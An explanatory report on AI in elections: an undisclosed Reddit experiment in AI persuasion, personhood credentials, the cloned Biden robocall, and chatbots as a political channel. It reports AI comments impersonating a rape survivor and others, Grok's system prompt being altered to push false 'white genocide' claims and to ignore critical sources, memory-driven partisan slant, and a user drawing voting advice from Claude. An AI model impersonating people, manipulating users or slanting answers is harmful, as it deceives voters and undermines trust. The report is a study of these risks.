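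The team posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments. Some made generic arguments. For others, one model guessed the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from past posts, and another used those guesses to tailor the reply. Users on the forum award a "delta" to someone who changes their mind. According to the team's draft paper, the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones.

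According to the draft, no user voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments. Reddit said afterwards that its systems had detected many of the accounts. Readers had only the text to judge, while Reddit could also see how the accounts behaved. This suggests that behaviour is the better basis for detection. But the remaining accounts kept posting for months, and the team was small and posted at a modest rate.

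The researchers first told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators objected strongly. Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part. The accounts had posed, among other things, as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In their instructions to the model, the researchers had falsely stated that users had given informed consent. The researchers replied that they had checked every comment for harm and that the question was too important to leave unstudied. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

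Apart from the ethical concerns, the delta figures deserve caution because deltas come only from people who invited disagreement, and some may have been awarded for an invented life story rather than an argument.

Forecasts assume much larger operations. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect groups of AI agents that keep lasting identities, remember earlier conversations and adjust to people's reactions with little human direction. They worry most about false consensus, in which a person changes their mind because everyone else seems to agree. They recommend continuous detection and stronger proof of identity. The forecast describes what the technology makes possible, and the Hungarian accounts, which used talking animals and had modest reach, fell far short of that.

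### Proof that an account belongs to a person

A platform could ask each user to prove that they are a person, whatever the account posts. The simplest way is to check a passport or a face, but that would expose dissidents, whistleblowers and anyone else with a good reason to be anonymous.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to avoid this. A trusted body, such as a government office, checks each applicant and issues one digital credential per person. The holder can then give a platform cryptographic proof that they have a valid credential without revealing which one. The platform receives a code that stays the same each time that person signs up, so it can limit how many accounts they open. Each person's code differs between platforms, so companies cannot use the codes to track someone across them.

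A limit of one account per person would make a fake crowd harder to create, because an operator who wanted 27,217 accounts would need the credentials of 27,217 people. The operator could still rent them. A credential also shows only that a person opened the account, and that person can let a model write every post.

It would also have had little effect on much of the Romanian campaign. TikTok told the authorities that the activity came from "coordinated volunteers", and the influencers were real people too, so both groups would have passed the check.

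Platforms could enforce existing rules against impersonation without new technology. In the five weeks before Romania's repeat election in May 2025, monitors found 323 TikTok accounts that impersonated candidates or parties, according to Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy*. To identify these accounts, TikTok needed to verify only the real candidates and compare other accounts' names and pictures with theirs.

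### Calls and texts

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, between 5,000 and 25,000 voters received a call in an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice. The voice told Democrats to save their vote for November. The caller ID showed the number of a former state Democratic Party chair, who had nothing to do with the call.

American phone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to catch false caller IDs. The company where a call begins attaches a digital signature with one of three grades. A means the company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number, B means it knows only the customer, and C means it knows only where the call entered its network. The receiving company checks the signature and can block the call or warn the person who answers.

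In New Hampshire the system failed at the first step, when Lingo Telecom, the company that put the calls on the network, gave them an A rating although the caller had no right to use the number. The signature was technically valid, so companies further along had less reason to suspect the calls. Caller authentication is only as reliable as the first company's check on its customer, a weakness it shares with advertiser verification. It also does not examine the voice, so a call with a cloned voice would pass if it came from the caller's own number.

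Traceback worked better. Investigators start with the company that delivered a call and ask each company which one passed it on, until they reach the source. By February 6 the state's attorney general had named the Texas company that placed the calls, which was fast for an investigation but two weeks after the primary. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the calls and had paid a magician $150 to make the recording.

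The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller ID, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him in June 2025 of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. He had argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it, and that he wanted to warn people about AI. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers more strictly. Its penalty may matter more for later campaigns, because the risk of a similar penalty gives phone companies a reason to refuse suspicious customers.

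In February 2024 the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. Campaigns therefore need consent before they use one to call a mobile phone. They may still make up to three such calls to a home landline in 30 days without consent. In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose AI voices. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held that trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 law, which weakened the agency's position.

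Text messages face looser limits. Phone carriers require bulk senders to register, and political groups usually have to verify their identity first. But since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, the federal consent rule for automatic dialling generally hasn't covered systems that text people from a stored list. A registered campaign can therefore text its list and let a model answer the replies. Registration makes the sender traceable but doesn't limit how long or how persuasively the model argues.

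Nobody keeps a public archive of campaign calls and texts, so there is no total for AI-made ones comparable to the $187 million for AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms. The campaign finance reports that Gueorguieva and colleagues examined are only a partial substitute, because a campaign may pay for AI callers through a consultant whose bill doesn't list them.

### Whether ad bans pushed campaigns into these channels

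Some evidence from Hungary points to a shift towards using influencers and supporters to spread political messages. In August 2025, after Meta had announced its ban but before it took effect, the operator of an Instagram page offered to buy about 50 popular meme accounts for up to €10,000 each, according to Liberties. Several owners suspected that the buyer wanted them for pro-government messages. After the ban, Fidesz relied on trained supporters and right-wing influencers to spread its posts. In Internazionale's *Hungary’s PM Orban mobilises online backers for election challenge* (2026), Péter Krekó of Political Capital said that the ban had forced the party to become more creative because "the carpet bombing approach no longer works".

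The timing of the meme offers and Krekó's account are both consistent with displacement, but neither shows how much money moved. The Liberties briefs conclude that influence shifted to less transparent methods, but they rely on documented cases and have no comparable count of paid influencer posts or fake accounts from before the ban.

All three channels were in use before Meta and Google banned political ads in 2025. Liberties found that influencers had played a major part in an earlier Hungarian campaign. Romania's influencer scheme took place in 2024, when a party could still buy political ads on Facebook. The 2025 bans therefore cannot have encouraged the scheme, though TikTok's older ban might have encouraged it on that platform. In *The inauthentic network industry* (2025), EFOR, a Romanian think tank, counted 600 inauthentic videos with more than 100 million views in total over 30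 days before Romania's repeat election in spring 2025. The videos promoted several candidates, and 180 of them supported Crin Antonescu, the governing coalition's candidate. EFOR concluded that politicians had taken Georgescu's campaign as a model.

Commercial growth also made influencers easier to hire. Gui and colleagues cite a global influencer market of $21.1 billion in 2023 and a forecast of $33.3 billion for 2027, which implies growth of about 12% a year even without a political ad ban. Campaigns also began using AI calls where platforms still sold political ads. In December 2023, Shamaine Daniels, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Pennsylvania, was using an AI caller to talk with voters.

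In one Hungarian case, however, a network of fake accounts first manipulated Facebook's recommendations and later also bought ads, according to a March 2026 Telex report cited by Liberties. The network's operators evidently still found ads worth buying under the ban.

The bans therefore probably added to an existing trend, at least in Hungary. A better estimate of their effect would compare similar parties' spending on influencers, texts and calls before and after October 2025, both in the EU and in a country where Meta still sells political ads, such as the United Kingdom. If spending rose equally in both, the bans would not explain the increase.

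A campaign that loses its ads and turns to volunteers and fake accounts can keep trying to persuade people, but it may reach far fewer of them. In Hungary, the National Resistance Movement's videos drew few viewers without paid promotion, and Fidesz's supporter networks added only a little to the party's reach.

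## When the chatbot is itself the channel

A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't need ads, volunteers or fake accounts to reach voters, because voters come to it with questions. The company also decides how the model answers and runs the app that shows the answer. If a voter asks ChatGPT which Senate candidate would do more about drug prices, no ad platform reviews the reply, no archive records it and no targeting rule applies to it.

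MIT political scientist Adam Berinsky says the jump from persuading voters in a lab to deciding an election "still has to clear the delivery problem" (MIT Political Science, *Adam Berinsky quoted in editorial by Thomas B. Edsall*). A chatbot provider already has an audience, which solves part of that problem, but users still have to bring up politics.

The provider can exploit this position by steering the answers. Outsiders can try to exploit it too, by shaping the sources a chatbot draws on or buying ads next to its answers.

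### How often voters ask

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from a single week. The table also includes figures from two other Anthropic publications, *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) and *Elections and AI in 2024*, and from *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, an outside analysis of data that Anthropic released.

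| Period | Subject | Share of Claude use |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks before the 2024 election | Elections (all Anthropic products) | Just over 1% |
| April–May 2026 | Politics and public records as the main topic (US) | About 0.5% |
| One week before mid-October 2026 | Politics, public policy or social issues (US) | 5.75% |
| Same week | Elections or voting (US) | 0.51% |
| Same week | Whom or what to vote for (US) | 0.01% |
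| Election Day 2026 | Politics, broadly defined (US) | About 10% |
| Election Day 2026 | Elections or voting (US) | Over 5% |

The definitions differ, so the rows do not form a single trend. But the share of conversations about elections or voting was about ten times as high on Election Day as in the earlier week.

Only about one in 50 election conversations that week included a request for a voting recommendation, but Anthropic found that people were much more likely to want help choosing in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters usually know little about these contests, so they have less of the context that, in Zaller's model, helps people reject a slanted message. A biased answer about a judge may therefore matter more than one about a president.

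Polls suggest much wider use than these shares do. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for election information, depending on how the pollster asks. The lower figure comes from the Pew Research Center and the higher from a survey by two civic groups, NCoC and the Carter Center.

Unlike the polls, which count people, Anthropic counts conversations. Suppose 100 people each have 50 chatbot conversations a month, and 0.51% of those 5,000 conversations concern elections. Those roughly 25 conversations could come from 25 different people, a quarter of the group.

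Another estimate seems too low for an election season. The AI-marketing company Evertune estimated that people ask chatbots 650,000 political questions a week, mostly on ChatGPT and Google AI, according to NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*. Even Pew's 8% represents about 21 million adults, and at that rate they would need more than seven months to ask one question each. Evertune may have undercounted, or most people may ask close to election day, as they did with Claude.

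### Steering by the provider

On May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. A system prompt is the instructions a model receives before the user's message. According to IT-Online, xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated its policies. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reported that for several hours Grok made false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, even in response to unrelated questions.

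Whoever modified Grok bypassed xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. They only had to edit its instructions, not retrain the model.

Users caught the change quickly because the claims appeared in conversations about other subjects. Grok also replies publicly on X, where people can compare its answers. An instruction to favour one candidate only when a user asked about that candidate would have been much harder to notice, especially in private chats.

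In an earlier, subtler change, an employee told Grok in February 2025 to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, according to an xAI engineering lead cited in *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*. xAI reversed the change after users pointed it out. Leaving out sources can slant an answer even if every sentence in it is true. Both cases became public because users noticed them, so they do not show how often steering goes unnoticed.

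Governments can also put pressure on providers. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order barring federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", as Fortune (2025) reported. The order covers only what agencies buy, but a company may prefer to sell the same model to everyone. This could make answers more balanced or bring them closer to the government's views, depending on who decides what counts as an ideological agenda.

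Based on the polls, if half of the people who ask an AI about an election use the same chatbot, its provider could slant the answers that roughly 4% to 20% of voters receive. In a state with a million voters, the 1-point effect from the eight-week experiment with hidden persuasion would then change about 400 to 2,000 votes, though that effect is uncertain. It could be larger for people who ask because they are undecided, and smaller for those who already know the candidates.

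### Answers that depend on who asks

A chatbot's answers can also vary with the user's politics without anyone at the company choosing a side. ChatGPT's memory feature uses earlier conversations to tailor new answers. The Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton University tested the feature's effect in the last four days before the 2026 midterms.

The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent each question through each person's own account twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies then rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without being told which answers had used memory.

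The researchers asked each question twice in each setting because ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice. They could then separate the effect of memory from this ordinary variation:

memory effect = gap between answers with and without memory − gap between answers in the same setting.

The effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers also moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, since the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources.

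These averages are small, but individual answers sometimes changed much more. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy received an answer rated 0 without memory and −3 with it, because the second answer recommended the Democratic candidate. For a Republican in Ohio who cared about drug costs, memory moved the rating from −1.5 to 0, which made the answer more balanced by shifting it towards the user's party.

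The analysis is preliminary, and the study did not measure whether the answers changed anyone's opinion. An answer that leans towards the party the user already supports seems more likely to reinforce a vote than to change it.

### Campaigns that try to change the answers

Campaigns cannot edit a provider's system prompt, but they can change the pages a chatbot finds when it searches the web. Marketers call this answer-engine optimization, after search-engine optimization, the older practice of getting a website to rank higher in search results.

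Run for Something, a progressive group that supports Democratic candidates, built a tool called CampSight. According to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, the tool asks chatbots questions in real browser sessions and records how they describe a candidate. It can pose as different kinds of voter, such as a single mother worried about child care or a retiree worried about Social Security.

Dustin Lloyd, a candidate for the Missouri legislature, used CampSight to improve his website. CampSight suggested keywords for his policy pages and code that would help chatbots find the site. Run for Something is also working on recommendations about which media outlets candidates should approach, based on how often chatbots cite them.

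The group found that chatbots often left out paywalled publications and news companies that had sued AI companies. The chatbots cited Reddit and LinkedIn far more than Facebook or Instagram, and relied heavily on Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan online encyclopedia of American politics. A newspaper that blocks AI companies from copying its articles may therefore have less influence on an answer than a Reddit thread.

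Evertune's study, commissioned by a Democratic-aligned public relations firm, suggests that ordinary clear writing helps. Its researchers compared chatbots' answers about the two candidates for a Senate seat in Georgia. The chatbots repeatedly cited the website of the Democrat, Jon Ossoff, because its issue pages were detailed and clearly labelled. On the economy, however, the researchers found that chatbots explained the Republican argument more coherently, which they attributed partly to the party's more consistent message.

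Much of this is normal campaigning and may help voters. Amanda Litman, a co-founder of Run for Something, said that for a while chatbots did not list the Democratic candidate when asked about Mississippi's Senate race. She blamed a lack of well-structured information. A better website would have corrected that answer.

The same weakness makes planted sources a risk. If a chatbot can find only one clear page about an obscure race, whoever writes that page can shape the answer. A fake institute like the one OpenAI linked to Russian operators could publish such a page under a neutral name. The platform's usual ways of finding fake accounts would not help, because no account has to post anything.

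Whether these efforts win votes is much less clear. Run for Something says in a case study that unflattering chatbot answers contributed to Tom Steyer's defeat in California's primary for governor. Chatbots ranked him sixth on issues such as the cost of living, and he finished third after spending more than $200 million of his own money. But third was better than the chatbots ranked him, and many other things could explain his loss. Run for Something also has an interest in persuading campaigns that the problem matters.

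Strategists disagree about how much effort this deserves. Some told NOTUS that campaigns still do too little even to improve their results in ordinary search engines. Others said they had already had some success shaping chatbots' answers and suspected that other groups were quietly doing the same.

### Ads next to the answers

Chatbot ads follow part of the familiar delivery route, because an outside buyer has to submit an ad, which the chatbot company can refuse. OpenAI's *Ad policies*, first published in March 2026, disallows all government ads, ads that encourage or discourage voting, and ads for or against candidates, parties, public policies and positions on contested social issues. These rules would have blocked the Hungarian government's "National Consultation" ads, but they also prevent a nonpartisan group from running ads that remind people to register to vote.

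A second rule keeps all ads out of conversations about political advocacy, persuasion or campaigning, so even a shoe company's ad should not appear while a user is drafting a speech for a candidate.

OpenAI reviews the advertiser, the ad and its landing page, and the conversations in which the ad may appear. Most of this review is automated, but people check some cases. Ads may not link directly to a messaging chat, which makes it harder to use an innocent-looking ad to send users straight to a persuasive bot. An advertiser's website may still offer messaging.

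This policy is easier to enforce than Meta's ban in the EU. Meta accepts most kinds of ads and has to pick out the political ones, while OpenAI mainly accepts ads from a short list of consumer categories, such as household goods and travel. A candidate's video about hospital waiting times would fit none of them. This advantage will shrink if OpenAI adds categories, as it expects to do. The ban on political ads may also not last, since OpenAI promised it only for "this cycle".

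There is little outside evidence on how well OpenAI enforces these rules. The marketing-software company SE Ranking tracked ads in ChatGPT and reported an ad rate of 28.76% for prompts in its "News & Politics" category, according to Search Engine Journal. But many of those prompts were about newspaper subscriptions, and the leading advertiser was a direct mail company, so the data cannot show whether ads appeared in conversations that the placement rule protects.

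SE Ranking also compared each ad with the prompt it accompanied and with randomly chosen prompts. In News & Politics, 54.2% of ad appearances were no closer in meaning to their own prompt than to a random one, compared with 2.6% for pets. Advertisers were apparently not using political questions to promote closely related products.

Researchers could test OpenAI's ad screening directly by submitting disguised political ads and counting how many it accepted. They could also collect ads from volunteers' accounts, as the Princeton team did with answers. OpenAI's policy describes internal monitoring and a way for users to report ads, but it mentions no public archive. Researchers have searched for undeclared political ads that Meta missed, but outsiders cannot do the same for OpenAI without such an archive.

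### Auditing a private conversation

Someone suspicious of a Facebook ad can look it up and see the same video voters saw. But a chatbot's answer may appear only once, to one person, and publishing it could expose what that person told the chatbot about their job, health or politics.

Outside auditors therefore have to collect answers by putting their own questions to the chatbots. From July to November 2024, a team at MIT put 12,000 election questions to a dozen leading models almost daily and collected more than 16 million answers (Fortune, 2025). Asking identical questions repeatedly can reveal a sudden change like the one in Grok. The team found that the traits the models associated with each candidate shifted over time. Such a shift does not prove steering, because the news about the candidates also changed.

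Auditors often query a model through an API, which lets a program send it prompts directly. This is cheap, but the consumer app can have different instructions, search tools and memory. A provider could also hide its steering by adding it only to the app, or only for users in one state.

How testers connected to a chatbot became part of a dispute before the midterms. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports on a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which found that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics from seven chatbots were wrong or outdated and that 5.9% could mislead a voter. Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information about one time in three. According to McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), Anthropic objected that part of the test had used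 its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had got comparable results on the web version.

The wording of the questions matters too. The Princeton team found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. But when NPR pressed five chatbots, four produced lists of candidates to vote for.

A case in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) shows how a user can get past a chatbot's initial caution. A liberal voter in Los Angeles who wanted to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt, asked Claude to consult progressive groups and suggest strategic options in the mayoral primary. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of Nithya Raman. An audit limited to one question per conversation would miss advice like this, so the fixed set of prompts should include follow-up questions.

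Publishing system prompts would let outsiders check a chatbot's instructions directly. After the Grok episode, xAI promised to post its prompts and a record of changes on GitHub. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reported in May 2025 that xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies to make their prompts public. A published prompt would expose a crude instruction to praise a candidate, provided it was the prompt in use, but not a slant that came from training or the choice of search results. Auditors need to compare answers with prompts to detect such a slant.

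Providers can also share data about real conversations. According to its account of one such project, Anthropic gave research groups at Stanford and Oxford, and the AI evaluation organization METR, access to an analysis of roughly 250,000 conversations each. The groups chose their own questions, and Anthropic limited its right to review their work to matters such as privacy and accuracy. The researchers received descriptions of groups of conversations and the number in each, but not the conversations themselves. Such data can show how many people ask about a ballot measure, but an outsider cannot read the answers to check them for slant.

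Disclosing sponsored sources would address outside influence on a chatbot's answers. Chatbots often link to their sources, but users cannot tell from a link that a campaign paid for the page. If a news site labels an article as sponsored and a chatbot summarizes it without the label, the user does not see the warning. A provider could include such labels in the chatbot's answers and mark candidates' own websites, but it could not label a planted page whose owner hides the sponsor.

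European law covers ads in chatbots more clearly than it covers the chatbots' own answers. The TTPA's rules on labels and consent would apply to a paid political ad. A deliberately slanted answer might also count as political advertising, because the law's definition includes messages produced in-house, but a regulator would have to prove that the provider designed the answer to influence a vote.

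The DSA's duties on election risks and ad archives would apply to a chatbot only if the European Commission designated it as a very large platform or search engine. In the United States, state laws on AI in elections mostly deal with deepfakes and disclaimers. A law that requires labels on fake videos of candidates does not cover a chatbot's answer that is true but leaves out important facts.
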